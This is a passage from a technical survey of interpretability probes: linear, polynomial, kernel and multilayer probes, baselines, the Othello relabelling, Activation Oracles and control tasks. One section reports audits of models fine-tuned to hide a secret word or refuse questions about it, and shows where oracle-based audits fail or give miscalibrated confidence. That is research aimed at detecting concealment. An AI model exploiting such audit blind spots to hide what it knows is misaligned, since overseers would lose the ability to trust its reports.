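The original argument for linear probes, in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), concerned image classifiers. The last layer of such a network is itself a linear classifier, so the earlier layers have to make the classes linearly separable. A probe measures how separable the classes are at a given layer. On ResNet-50, a network trained to classify photographs, the probes' error fell almost steadily from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. The layers can't add information about the photograph, so the error fell because they put the existing information into a form that a linear classifier could use more easily.

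Linear probes also have the practical advantage that training them is a convex problem, so training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

Alain and Bengio's argument covers the labels that a network learns to output, but not an intermediate value such as a + b in (a + b) × c, because the last layer never has to sort problems by that sum. Later proofs that training produces linear codes have a similar gap. Lee and colleagues point out that these proofs apply only to a language model's last layer, while experiments tend to find the clearest linear codes in the middle layers. Whether a model represents a relation linearly may also depend on how often the two related things appear together in the training text. One study in Lee and colleagues' survey found linear relations for frequent pairs such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones such as companies and their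 chief executives.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue from the transformer's architecture instead:

1. Parts of a transformer pass information to each other through linear maps, such as the output matrix and the matrix that an attention head applies to whatever it copies.
2. Suppose one of these maps reads a feature f. Then there is a direction w such that w · h depends only on the value of f, in every context.
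3. Two contexts with the same value of f must then have the same w · h, and their activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w.
4. The information about f that this map reads therefore lies along the same directions in every context.

Step 2 assumes most of what a linear probe is supposed to test. The theorem covers only "communicable" features, whose definition requires that a linear map can recover them. The argument explains why a probe trained on some contexts should work on others if the model reads the feature linearly, but it doesn't establish which intermediate values a model reads that way. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that their result may not hold for features that act through nonlinear steps, such as determining which positions an attention head reads.

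Saurez and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this assumption matters. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with a small nonlinear network in place of the output matrix. The transformer was correct on about 95% of validation problems, but a linear probe on the same activations was correct on only about 20%. In some training runs the transformer arranged the numbers in a circle, and in those runs the linear probe succeeded too. They conclude that linear readouts force linear codes. But in an ordinary transformer, nonlinear feed-forward steps follow the middle layers, so a value that only those steps use could also be encoded in a way that a linear probe misses.

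*A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) offers another explanation based on "filler-role" structure, in which an activation is approximately a sum of terms that each tie an item to a role, such as the third number in a list or the subject of a sentence. The study compared linear probes built directly from this structure with trained ones. If a and b each have their own term in such a sum, a linear probe can read either.

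### How a linear probe adds two numbers

Suppose an activation encodes a and b linearly. Then there are weights and offsets such that w_a · h + c_a = a and w_b · h + c_b = b. Adding the two equations gives a third probe:

(w_a + w_b) · h + (c_a + c_b) = a + b

A linear probe can recover a + b exactly from an activation vector h that stores a and b separately, even if the model never adds them. For example, if the first two entries of h are a = 3 and b = 4, a probe that gives each a weight of 1 and every other entry a weight of 0 outputs 7. Other weights would give 3a − 2b or any other weighted sum of a and b.

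The assumption that a and b are encoded linearly is realistic. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) used linear probes to recover the input numbers from models' activations on questions such as "What is the sum of 5678 and 1234?".

A linear probe can predict the difference between two numbers even if the model stored only the numbers, because the probe can subtract them. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the first difference between numbers in a prompt. At one token position, R² stabilized above 0.8 after layer 7. As a control, the study probed for the difference at another position, where R² was negative. This shows that the information is specific to a position, but not whether the model stored the difference itself there. The study then intervened on the model's activations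 to test whether the model used the difference.

Inspecting the probe's weights doesn't help. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) gives the standard formula for the weights of a linear regression probe:

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

Each row of X is an activation, each row of Y is its label, and λ sets the penalty on large weights. For a given X and λ, the probe's weights are a linear function of the labels. The weights for a + b are therefore the weights for a plus the weights for b, even when the model has computed the sum and stored it in a separate direction.

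The scores for a and b separately are more useful. If a and b are independent and equally spread out, a perfect code of each kind gives the following results:

| What the activation holds | R² for a | R² for b | R² for a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only a + b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| a, b and a + b | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the middle row, with digits from 0 to 9, the probes for a and b each predict 3.5 for the problem 3 + 4, and their errors cancel in the sum. A high score for the sum with low scores for both addends is therefore good evidence that the addition happened before the probe. If all three scores are high, the probes don't show whether the model added the digits.

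### Products and remainders

A linear probe can't compute an exact product from separate codes for a and b. Whatever its weights, its output has the form f(a) + g(b). The outputs for (1, 1) and (2, 2) must then add up to the same total as the outputs for (1, 2) and (2, 1). But the products add up to 1 + 4 = 5 for the first two inputs and 2 + 2 = 4 for the last two.

A linear probe on separate codes for a and b also cannot recover the last digit of a + b, which is the sum modulo 10. The pairs (0, 0) and (5, 5) give 0, while (0, 5) and (5, 0) give 5. This is the exclusive-or pattern again, so no such probe gets all four right.

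A linear probe can score highly without recovering a value exactly. If a and b are digits from 1 to 9, with every pair equally common, the best linear guess for ab is 5a + 5b − 25. It gives 10 for 3 × 4 instead of 12, yet its R² over all pairs is 0.88. An R² of 0.88 for the product would therefore not be evidence that the model had multiplied anything.

The score for the last digit of a + b depends on the type of probe. With digits from 0 to 9, a regression probe gets an R² of 0, because neither a nor b alone helps predict the last digit. A softmax probe can get 75 of the 100 pairs right. It can compute a + b and assign each digit to a single range of sums, so that it answers correctly for sums from 4 to 13 and fails only on sums below 4 and above 13.

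These limits apply to activations that encode a and b separately. They can fail once a network's layers have mixed the inputs, as they did for the quotient in Darade and Thorat's untrained networks.

### Input and untrained-network baselines

An input-embedding baseline is the same kind of probe trained on the model's token vectors before the first layer. If v depends on several tokens, the probe needs all of their vectors, concatenated. The vector for "=" alone contains neither a nor b, so a probe on any layer that had only copied them to that position would outperform the baseline. With all the vectors, the baseline measures how much of v a linear decoder can compute from the input alone.

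A linear probe on the input embeddings may be able to recover a sum perfectly. Suppose the prompts use 100 different number tokens, and none of their vectors is a weighted sum of the others. The probe can then assign each token its numerical value and add two of them, even if the vectors are random. No layer can beat a perfect baseline, so a linear probe's accuracy on a + b can't show that the model added. For the product of two digits from 1 to 9, a layer would have to beat a baseline R² of 0.88.

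Simpler input baselines use only the words in the prompt. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), for example, requires one of its probes to beat a classifier based on weighted word counts by at least ten percentage points. But word counts ignore word order, so this baseline is easy to beat on tasks where order matters.

An untrained-network baseline measures what the probe can extract from a model with the same architecture and random weights. Alain and Bengio found that the layers of an untrained network cut probe error on handwritten digits from 8% to 2%. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) compared trained and random networks in a simulation with known hidden variables. As the random network grew wider, the R² for these variables approached 1, and at 1,024 units it matched the trained network's.

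The simulation also included a regression in the opposite direction, predicting the activations from the hidden variables. This "reverse R²" was only about 0.2 for the random network, because most of the variation in its activations was not a linear function of the variables. The test is harder to apply to an intermediate value in a language model, because an activation holds much besides that value, so reverse R² would probably be low even if the model had computed the value. In the simulation, reverse R² also fell for some trained networks when training included no penalty on large weights.

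*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applied the untrained-network baseline to Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training. One task was indirect-object identification. After "Lisa and Jane went to the store. Jane waited. Lisa gave the ring to", the model should predict Jane. A linear probe on the final activation had to classify the recipient as the first or second name in the prompt.

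On Pythia-6.9B, this probe scored 0.928 before training. A word-count baseline would not have revealed the problem, because each prompt had a partner with the same words and the opposite answer, so word counts could do no better than 50%. An untrained transformer still passes on some information about word order, and that was probably enough for the probe. Without the untrained baseline, a score above 0.9 early in training would have looked like evidence that the model had learned to identify the recipient.

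He and colleagues found the same problem with number comparison, using prompts such as "Which is greater, 64 or 84?". On this task and two similar ones, probes scored between 0.86 and 0.89 before the model was trained. The probe probably learned a value for each number token and compared the values itself. He and colleagues conclude that these results do not show that the model encodes the comparison.

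Subject-verb agreement gave better evidence that training had made information more accessible to a probe before the model could express it. For prompts such as "The keys to the cabinet", a probe for whether the subject was singular or plural scored 0.60 at initialization and 0.93 after 512 of 143,000 training steps. At step 512, the model was still no better than chance at choosing between "is" and "are".

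On some tasks, probes of an untrained model score almost exactly at chance. *Inside the Loop* (2026) studied transformers that follow a chain of links from one node to the next, where the intermediate values are the nodes along the way. Probes for these nodes scored within 0.008 of chance (1 in 16) on an untrained model, so the signal in the trained models came from training.

The two baselines rule out different explanations for a high score:

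| Baseline | What a higher score at the trained layer shows | What could still explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of all relevant tokens | The layers made v more accessible than it was in the input | Random mixing, which needs no training |
| Untrained network | Training made v more accessible | Clearer codes for a and b, which the probe combines |

The last entry matters most for sums. If training makes a and b easier to decode linearly, a linear probe for a + b will also improve, even if the model still doesn't add them. Conversely, a score no higher than the untrained network's doesn't show that the trained model failed to compute v, because there is little room for improvement when the baseline is 0.93.

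### Sample size, regularization and unseen inputs

An activation in Pythia-6.9B has 4,096 numbers, and the simple agreement task had 320 prompts. A linear classifier with that many inputs can fit any assignment of two labels to up to 4,097 points, unless the points are specially arranged. High accuracy on the training prompts is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the label, so the probe has to be judged on held-out prompts. Alain and Bengio warned of this problem and suggested reducing the number of features. He et al. checked for it by fitting the same probe to random numbers instead of activations, and its held-out accuracy on the agreement task stayed near chance.

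Regularization, the penalty on large weights, also limits overfitting, but it makes some values harder to read than others. *Compressed Computation* (2025) shows this with a toy network for computing the logical AND of pairs of bits. A linear readout could recover both a single input bit and the exclusive-or of two bits. The squared weights summed to about 46 for the single bit and 267 for the exclusive-or, so a penalty on squared weights would be almost six times as large for the exclusive-or. A strong penalty can therefore make a readable value look absent, and a weak one lets the probe construct a value from weak signals. A result that holds only for a narrow range of penalties is less trustworthy.

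Researchers also have to decide what must be new in the test set. For a probe of a + b, there are several options:

- If only the prompts are new, the probe may have memorized that the pair (3, 4) goes with 7.
- If the pairs are new, it can't have memorized them, but it may have learned a value for each number token.
- If the numbers themselves are new, the probe needs a code that varies systematically with size.

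He and colleagues tested each pair of numbers with both orderings held out of the training set, but the individual numbers recurred in other pairs. This is how probes on an untrained network could compare numbers so well. Even the strictest split doesn't stop a probe from doing the addition itself, because a probe that has learned to add a and b will also add numbers it hasn't seen.

Training and test sets can overlap even when no token appears in both. He and colleagues trained linear probes to sort the rows of Pythia's output matrix into word categories. For 37% of the positive test tokens, the training set contained a variant of the same word, such as "Dog" for "dog". When they kept all variants of a word on the same side of the split, median accuracy fell only from 0.874 to 0.841, but accuracy for one category fell to chance.

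A probe's label may already be part of the input. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) points out that a single token can contain several digits. A probe for one digit of a result could then read that digit from a token that contains it.

### What a failed linear probe shows

When a linear probe fails, its training procedure has found no weighted sum of activations that predicts v on held-out prompts at that layer and position. The cause can't be a bad local solution, because the training problem is convex, but it could be too few examples, too strong a penalty, the wrong position, or labels that don't match the model's own categories, as with the black and white Othello pieces.

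A linear probe may also miss a value because the model encodes it nonlinearly. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025), a linear probe on Gemma 2B IT failed at every layer to recover the first digit of the model's own answer to three-digit additions. A probe designed for circular codes recovered it, so the linear probe gave a false negative. But a nonlinear code may not be the whole explanation, because the model computes its next-token scores by applying a linear output matrix to the last layer. If the probe was applied at the position where the model was about to output the digit, a suitable linear classifier should have worked at that layer, and the probe's failure there would reflect how the researchers set it up or trained it.

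## Nonlinear probes and language-model decoders

A nonlinear probe can recover values, such as a position on a circle or the product of two features, that a linear probe misses because they are not weighted sums of the numbers in an activation. But it can also compute values that the model never computed. The most expressive decoders now in use are language models that take activations as input and answer questions about them in words.

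### Multilayer, kernel and polynomial probes

A multilayer probe is a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it has the form

probe(h) = W₂ · max(0, W₁h + b₁) + b₂

With enough hidden units, a nonlinear probe can approximate any continuous function of the activation. How much it can decode in practice depends on the number of units, the training data and the penalty on large weights.

A kernel probe compares h with the activations h₁, …, h_N in its training set:

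probe(h) = α₁k(h₁, h) + … + α_N k(h_N, h)

The kernel k measures how similar two activations are, and training sets the weights α. A common choice is the radial basis function, k(h, h′) = exp(−γ‖h − h′‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. If γ is very large, the probe does little more than look up the nearest training example.

A polynomial probe of degree 2 adds products of pairs of numbers to a linear probe:

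probe(h) = Σ q_ij h_i h_j + w · h + c

Multilayer, polynomial and kernel probes can all solve the two-bit example from state 1, where the activation holds only a and b and the target is v = ab. A multilayer probe can do this with two hidden units, and a polynomial probe needs only the term ab. A kernel probe can store the four possible activations and weight each by its label. Let q = exp(−4γ) be the similarity of two activations that differ in one bit. For the input (+1, +1), the identical stored activation contributes 1, the two that differ in one bit contribute −q each, and the opposite one contributes q², giving a positive total of (1 − q)². For (+1, −1) the total is −(1 − q)², and the other two cases follow by symmetry. The sign of the total therefore matches v for all four inputs, even though the probe compares the input with stored activations instead of multiplying a by b.

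Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ran this test with the two bits mixed into 64 numbers. A full degree-2 probe was always right, and a linear probe scored 50.1%. A linear threshold can reach 75%, but theirs scored lower because they trained it by logistic regression, which maximizes the probability of the correct labels. For exclusive-or on balanced data, that probability is highest when all the weights are zero. The same activations can therefore give a linear score of 50% or 75%, depending on how the probe is trained.

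Full polynomial probes quickly become too large. On the 512-number activations of the smallest Pythia model, Lee and Kondor's degree-2 probe had 131,841 parameters and took 44 minutes to train, against 38 seconds for a linear one. It was no better at telling singular from plural words. For activations of 5,120 numbers, it would need over 13 million parameters. They therefore rely mostly on a smaller version, which multiplies just two linear functions:

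probe(h) = α(p · h + p₀)(q · h + q₀) + w · h + w₀

They call this a rank-1 probe, and it is well suited to a target that is the product of two features.

### Circles, products and syntax trees

Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B, and numbers arranged in a spiral in three models that add two-digit numbers. Suppose an activation holds day k, numbered from 0 to 6, as the point (cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7)). A linear regression probe for k can reach an R² of at most 0.66, because days 6 and 0 are neighbours on the circle but far apart as numbers. A probe that calculates the angle from the cosine and sine recovers k exactly. But a linear probe with a softmax output also gets every day right, because each day can have weights that point towards its place on the circle. The first probe fails because it treats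 the day as a quantity instead of a category.

Month numbers alternate between odd and even around the circle of twelve months. Lee and Kondor tested polynomial probes on labels that alternate in this way around 2N points. For every N from 2 to 8, probes of degree N − 1 stayed at chance, while those of degree N scored 98.5–99.5%. A polynomial probe would therefore need degree 6 to separate odd months from even ones. However, a linear softmax probe could identify the month, and a lookup table could then convert the month to odd or even.

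A linear approximation to a product can score well, as it did for two digits. Lee and Kondor drew a width and a height at random between 0 and 1, mixed them into 64 numbers with some noise, and trained probes to predict the area. The full degree-2 probe reached an R² of 1.000 and the linear probe 0.853. The best linear guess from the width and height alone is (width + height)/2 − 1/4, which has an R² of 6/7, or about 0.857, so the linear probe did almost as well as it could without a product in the activation. The degree-2 probe's perfect score is not evidence of a stored product, because nothing had multiplied the two numbers before the probe did.

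Syntax is harder to probe because a tree describes relations between words. A structural probe learns a matrix B and uses the squared distance ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖² to predict how many links separate words i and j in the sentence's syntax tree. This is already a degree-2 function of the activations. White and colleagues (2021) built a kernel version, which, according to Lee and Kondor, has as many parameters as the original. It can still be more expressive, because a kernel lets the same number of parameters describe curved relations. A better fit with the kernel would show that the original probe had missed some syntactic information, but not whether the model had stored the distance between two words or the probe had computed it from their separate vectors.

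### The Othello board and the choice of target

In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested whether a transformer trained only on lists of Othello moves tracked the board. Their nonlinear probes recovered the contents of the squares from the model's activations, while linear probes did poorly. This suggested that the model encoded the board nonlinearly.

Nanda and colleagues overturned that interpretation in 2023 with the relabelling experiment that Lee and colleagues describe. Changing the labels from black and white to "mine" and "yours" cut the linear probes' error rate from 25–38% to about 1%, although the probes were no more expressive.

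With black as +1 and white as −1, a piece's colour is the product mt, where m is +1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if not, and t is +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. A nonlinear probe can multiply m by t, which is probably how the 2022 probes recovered the colours. Their success correctly indicated that the model tracked the board but gave a misleading picture of how.

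A poor choice of target can therefore look like a need for a more expressive probe. Researchers can check for this by splitting the data by a variable that might multiply the target. When black is about to move, t is always +1 and colour equals ownership, so a linear probe for colour should succeed on those positions. In the expression (a + b) × c, a researcher could fit one probe for a + b where c is positive and another where c is negative, in case the model stores the sum with its sign reversed when c is negative.

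Relabelling can also move part of the computation from the probe into the labels. To turn colour into ownership, a researcher multiplies it by t before training the probe. Similarly, multiplying the target v by b on state 1 changes the target to a, because v = ab and b² = 1. A linear probe reads a perfectly, but that does not show whether the network computed v. The 99% score for "mine" and "yours" is strong evidence that ownership is accessible, but it does not show that the model computed colour.

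### A stored value that looks like an uncomputed one

Suppose a third network computes v = ab and then stores it in scrambled form. Let r be a random bit, coded as +1 or −1, that is independent of a and b.

- State 3 holds (r, r × v).

Multiplying the two numbers gives r²v = v, so the value is recoverable. This table compares state 3 with state 1, which holds (a, b):

| First number | Second number | v | Share of cases in state 1 | Share of cases in state 3 |
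|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

The activations and the target have the same joint distribution in both states, so any decoder, however it is trained, will have the same expected score on both. The same is true of measures of information and description length that use only the activations and the values of v. No such score can distinguish the network that has done the multiplication from the one that hasn't.

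If r is whose turn it is and v is the colour, their product is ownership, so the Othello activations have the same form as state 3. The decoding scores would be the same whether the model stores colour in scrambled form or stores ownership and turn and never computes colour.

Other labels can separate state 1 from state 3. A probe for a scores 100% on state 1 and 50% on state 3, because a is equally likely to be +1 or −1 whatever r and v are. That test fails if the model also keeps copies of its inputs, so that the activation holds (a, b, r, r × v). A researcher who suspects a particular r can then fix it and vary a and b. The fourth number equals v or −v throughout, so a linear probe for v scores 100%. If the activation held only a, b and r, the probe would still be limited to 75%.

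This test requires an r that does not help determine v, because fixing b in state 1 would also make v linearly decodable, for the same reason as the relabelling trick. Researchers also may not know which r to try. Earlier layers would provide more direct evidence. In state 3, some step must have combined a and b, so blocking that step should remove v from the activation.

### Probes that survive a change of coordinates

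Lee and Kondor propose a principled way to choose a probe family. Suppose two models give identical scores to every token on every input. Let their final activations be h and h′, of equal length, and let their output matrices be W and W′. Then

W′h′ = Wh

for every input. If the columns of W′ are independent, we can solve this equation for h′, which gives h′ = Mh for a fixed matrix M. If the columns of W are also independent and the activations span the whole space, M is invertible. With an offset in the output step, a constant shift becomes possible too, so h′ = Mh + s. This is an affine change of coordinates.

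The two models behave identically, so a value should not count as accessible in one and inaccessible in the other merely because their coordinates differ. For example, suppose one model's activation is (v, r) and the other's is (v + r, v − r). Probes that can read only one number can recover v from the first activation but not from the second. Linear probes can recover it from both, because v is half the sum of the two numbers in the second activation. A suitable family should therefore contain, for every probe on h, a probe on h′ with the same outputs.

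The family of all continuous functions meets this condition, but it is far too expressive. Lee and Kondor therefore also require a finite-dimensional linear family, which means that every probe in it is a weighted sum of functions from one finite list. They prove that the only such families, apart from the one containing just zero, consist of all polynomials up to some fixed degree. Functions of a single number x illustrate why:

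- Replacing x by 2x + 1 turns x² into 4x² + 4x + 1, which is still a weighted sum of x², x and 1.
- Stretching eˣ gives e²ˣ, e³ˣ and so on. None of these is a weighted sum of the others, so no finite list covers them.
- Shifting max(0, x) moves its bend to a new place, and a finite list can cover only finitely many bends.

Linear probes are the degree-1 case. Multilayer probes fall outside the theorem because adding two such networks gives a larger network, so networks of a fixed size don't form a linear family. They do meet the stability condition, since their first layer can absorb any affine change. Lee and Kondor's own rank-1 probes don't form a linear family either, since the sum of two usually has rank 2.

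The theorem gives a stronger reason to avoid probes that depend on particular coordinates. Lee and Kondor fitted a degree-2 probe restricted to 50 products of coordinates, then changed the coordinates. With products in the same 50 positions, the probe's R² fell to −18.3, while a full degree-2 probe, rewritten for the new coordinates, gave the same predictions as before.

The results of training can also depend on the coordinates, even when the set of functions the probe family can express does not. On Pythia-70M, Lee and Kondor retrained several probes after each of 20 random changes of coordinates. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.001 for the rank-1 probe and 0.19 for a multilayer probe of similar size. A multilayer probe's failure is therefore weaker evidence that a value is absent than the probe's expressivity suggests, because a good solution may exist that training did not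 find.

The proof covers only the final activation. Many intermediate values appear in middle layers, where Lee and Kondor say other symmetries may apply. The proof also doesn't identify the right degree for a probe, and the degree needed to read a value can't show whether the model has computed it. State 2 stores v explicitly and needs a probe of degree 1. States 1 and 3 both need degree 2, although only one of those networks has done the multiplication.

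One of their experiments shows that the polynomial degree needed to compute a value can reflect the task instead of the model. They gave Pythia models sentences such as "A is true. B is false. C is true." and trained linear probes for the truth of A, B and C. They then fitted polynomials to these three scores. At every layer tested, the exclusive-or of A and B needed degree 2, and that of all three needed degree 3. Because the polynomials received only the three scores, they would have needed the same degrees even if a linear probe could have read the exclusive-or directly from the activations.

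### An agreement probe that computes agreement

Lee and Kondor's main language result concerns subject-verb agreement. They trained 30 linear probes for properties such as part of speech, number and tense, and applied each one to a subject and a verb, which gave 60 scores per pair. They then used a second probe to predict from these scores whether the two words agreed in number.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random agreeing pair scores higher than a random disagreeing pair. Random guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.

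| Model | Linear | Full degree 2 | Rank-1 degree 2 | Gain of rank-1 over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 | 16.8 points |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 19.0 points |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 | 20.0 points |

The rank-1 probe computes the agreement. Lee and Kondor took the subject and verb in every pair from different sentences, so that a probe couldn't tell the classes apart by checking whether two words shared a sentence. Because the model processed those sentences separately, it could not have computed whether the words agreed. The activations held each word's grammatical number, and the probe multiplied the two values, as a decoder does on state 1.

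The gain of 16.8–20.0 points therefore measures what multiplication adds to the probe. This fits Lee and Kondor's description of the probe as composing simpler features. In a related test on Pythia-410M, a fixed rule that applied thresholds to the probe scores, with no training on agreement, reached 80.5% balanced accuracy, compared with 86.3% for a trained degree-2 probe.

The linear scores also need explaining, because a linear probe that read only whether each word was singular or plural could not beat 0.5 if all four combinations were equally common. Most agreeing pairs were probably singular, so a probe that gives a point for each singular word would rank most agreeing pairs above the mixed ones. If three quarters of the agreeing pairs were singular, it would score 0.75.

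A test of whether a model computes agreement would need subjects and verbs from the same sentence. The cross-sentence scores could serve as a baseline, since they measure how well the decoder does on its own. Only a clear improvement over that baseline would suggest that the model had contributed to the result.

The full degree-2 probe is more expressive than the rank-1 probe but did worse because it overfitted, scoring at least 0.995 on its training pairs and only 0.82–0.87 on new ones. A simple product probe applied to the raw activations, which hold more information than the 60 scores, reached only 0.69–0.72. With limited data, a more expressive decoder can fail to recover information that a smaller, well-chosen one recovers.

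### Activation Oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. An Activation Oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study, and it works as follows:

1. Researchers run the target model on a prompt and record activations x₁, …, x_K from one layer.
2. They give the oracle a new prompt with the layer number, K placeholder tokens and a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?"
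3. After the oracle's second layer, they add each recorded activation to the oracle's own activation h_i at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length: h_i + ‖h_i‖ × x_i/‖x_i‖.
4. The oracle writes its answer.

The rescaling keeps the direction of x_i and discards its length. An oracle could therefore miss a value that the target model encodes only in the length of an activation.

Training used about a million examples of three kinds: questions about system prompts, yes-or-no classifications, and predictions of the tokens just before or after the recorded activations. Predicting earlier tokens helps the oracle learn to read activations, but it also teaches the oracle to reconstruct the prompt. If the oracle can recover "3 + 4" from the activations, it may be able to compute the 7 itself rather than read it from them.

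Karvonen and colleagues reduced this problem by asking for information that the prompt did not contain. One test used models that other researchers had fine-tuned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle, trained only on activations from the original model, named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best existing interpretability method. In another test, they fine-tuned models on the tastes and origins of invented people, then prompted them with only "My name is" and a name. Oracles for three open models correctly answered about 14% of questions about the person, compared with about 5% for copies without oracle training. On Claude Haiku 3.5, accuracy was 35%.

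Neither the prompt nor the oracle's training contained these facts, so scores above the guessing rate are evidence that the oracle extracted some information from the activations. It still missed much of what the fine-tuned models could report, since they answered over 80% of open questions correctly. Some of that information may not have been in the recorded activations, because the model may retrieve a person's favourite food only when asked about it.

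### What a description adds to the prompt

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tested two earlier methods of this kind. Patchscopes inserts one activation into a language model without further training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions from the activations of a whole prompt. Activation Oracles developed from LIT.

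They first tested whether the questions in a common benchmark could be answered without activations. The questions were about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. On Llama 3.1 8B, LIT averaged 64% and Patchscopes 38%. The same language model, given the prompt as text and no activations, also averaged 64%. On Ministral 8B, the text-only baseline reached 68%, higher than both methods.

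Li and colleagues trained a separate model to reconstruct the prompt from the activations of layer 15, then answered the questions from the reconstruction. This method scored 82% on currencies, compared with 79% for LIT. A correct answer on this benchmark is therefore no evidence that the target model retrieved the fact, because the decoder could have recovered the country's name and supplied the currency itself.

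They then fine-tuned target models on facts about invented people. When a reader might guess these facts from a person's name, LIT identified the country of origin in 72% of cases. Shuffling the facts among the people reduced its accuracy to 3%. With invented names and invented attributes, both methods scored zero on every question, although the target models had learned the facts.

In the reverse test, the decoder had learned the invented facts but the target model had not. A faithful decoder would have had nothing to report, but LIT gave the "right" answer in 12–45% of cases, depending on the attribute. Each attribute had at most ten possible answers, so guessing could account for the lowest score, but the 45% is harder to explain unless the decoder used facts it had learned itself. Answers produced that way are the same kind of false positive as in the Vienna example.

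Karvonen and colleagues' later results show that broader training can help an oracle recover some information that isn't in the prompt. But the prompt completely determines intermediate values, so the problem remains for them. If an oracle outputs 7 for "(3 + 4) × 5 =" and a text-only baseline does too, the result doesn't show whether the model's activations contain 7.

Li and colleagues suggest using inputs on which the target model and the decoder would give different answers. For arithmetic, these could be prompts that the target model gets wrong. If the model answers 40 to (3 + 4) × 5, it may have used 8 as the sum. A decoder that reports 8 is more likely to be reading the activations, while one that reports 7 may be doing the addition itself. A single case would be weak evidence, since the model could have made its mistake in the multiplication instead. A consistent match between reported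 sums and wrong answers would be good evidence.

### Blind spots and confidence

Great expressivity doesn't protect an oracle from false negatives. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to use one of five secret words without saying it. They then trained oracles on activations from these copies, expecting each oracle to become a specialist in its own copy's word. The opposite happened. Among the models they had trained to give hints, using only secret-word data, the results were:

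| Oracle's training activations | Named the exact word | Named the word or a close associate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 94% | 99% |
| Model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| Model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

All the oracles did worse on models trained to refuse questions about the word, and the differences were smaller for these models. Linear probes could still decode the missing word from activations inside the oracle, and further tests traced the failure to the layers that turn those activations into an answer. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because it was present in every training example and so never helped to distinguish one answer from another. An auditor who trained an oracle on the suspect model itself might have concluded that the secret was absent.

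Bersia and Gaintseva also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the almost perfect results of their linear probes on the fine-tuned models. Each fine-tuned copy had one secret word, and activations from the same copy appeared in both the training and the test data, so a probe could have learned to recognise the copy instead of the word.

An oracle's stated confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, tested four oracles with 8 to 27 billion parameters on 20 secret words, using 6,000 samples for each oracle and method. They asked the oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC between 0.40 and 0.53, and one oracle wrote "100" almost every time.

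Much of the error came from the format of the answer. In free text, the oracles named the right word in 22–43% of cases, and most wrong answers were generic words such as "secret" or "password". Torrielli and colleagues then compared the probabilities the oracle assigned to the 20 candidate words and chose the most probable one. Accuracy rose to 53–65%, and the probability of the chosen word separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.92–0.96. Even when none of 20 sampled answers contained the secret word, this method identified it about 25% of the time, compared with 5% by chance.

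A researcher could test for an intermediate value in the same way, by scoring 7 against sums from other prompts. This would reduce false negatives caused by vague answers, but high confidence in 7 would not rule out that the oracle did the addition itself.

The choice of layer also matters. One of Torrielli and colleagues' oracles was right 6% of the time with activations from halfway through the target model and 41% of the time with activations from three quarters of the way through.

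## Control tasks and selectivity

When a flexible probe finds an intermediate value, part of its score may come from the probe's own ability to learn the task. To measure that part, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They train the probe a second time on the same activations, but with made-up labels that the model cannot have learned.

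### Random labels for words

Hewitt and Liang studied ELMo, an older language model with recurrent layers instead of attention. The real task was part-of-speech tagging, which gives each word in a sentence one of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. They built the control task as follows:

1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. For each word, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with roughly the same frequencies as in the real task.
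3. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
4. Train a probe of the same form on these labels, and test it on sentences left out of its training.

In their example, "ran" gets label 10 both in "The cat ran quickly" and in "The dog ran after", while "cat" gets 37 and "dog" gets 15. ELMo cannot have learned these labels, because they are random. A probe can still learn them, because each word keeps the same label in every sentence, so the probe only has to identify the word from its activation and memorize the label. On words that never occurred in its training data, the probe does no better than chance.

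Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

High selectivity means the probe does well on the real task and could not have done so by memorizing a label for each word.

### Results on ELMo

These are the main results for ELMo's first layer, in percent and percentage points:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
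|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

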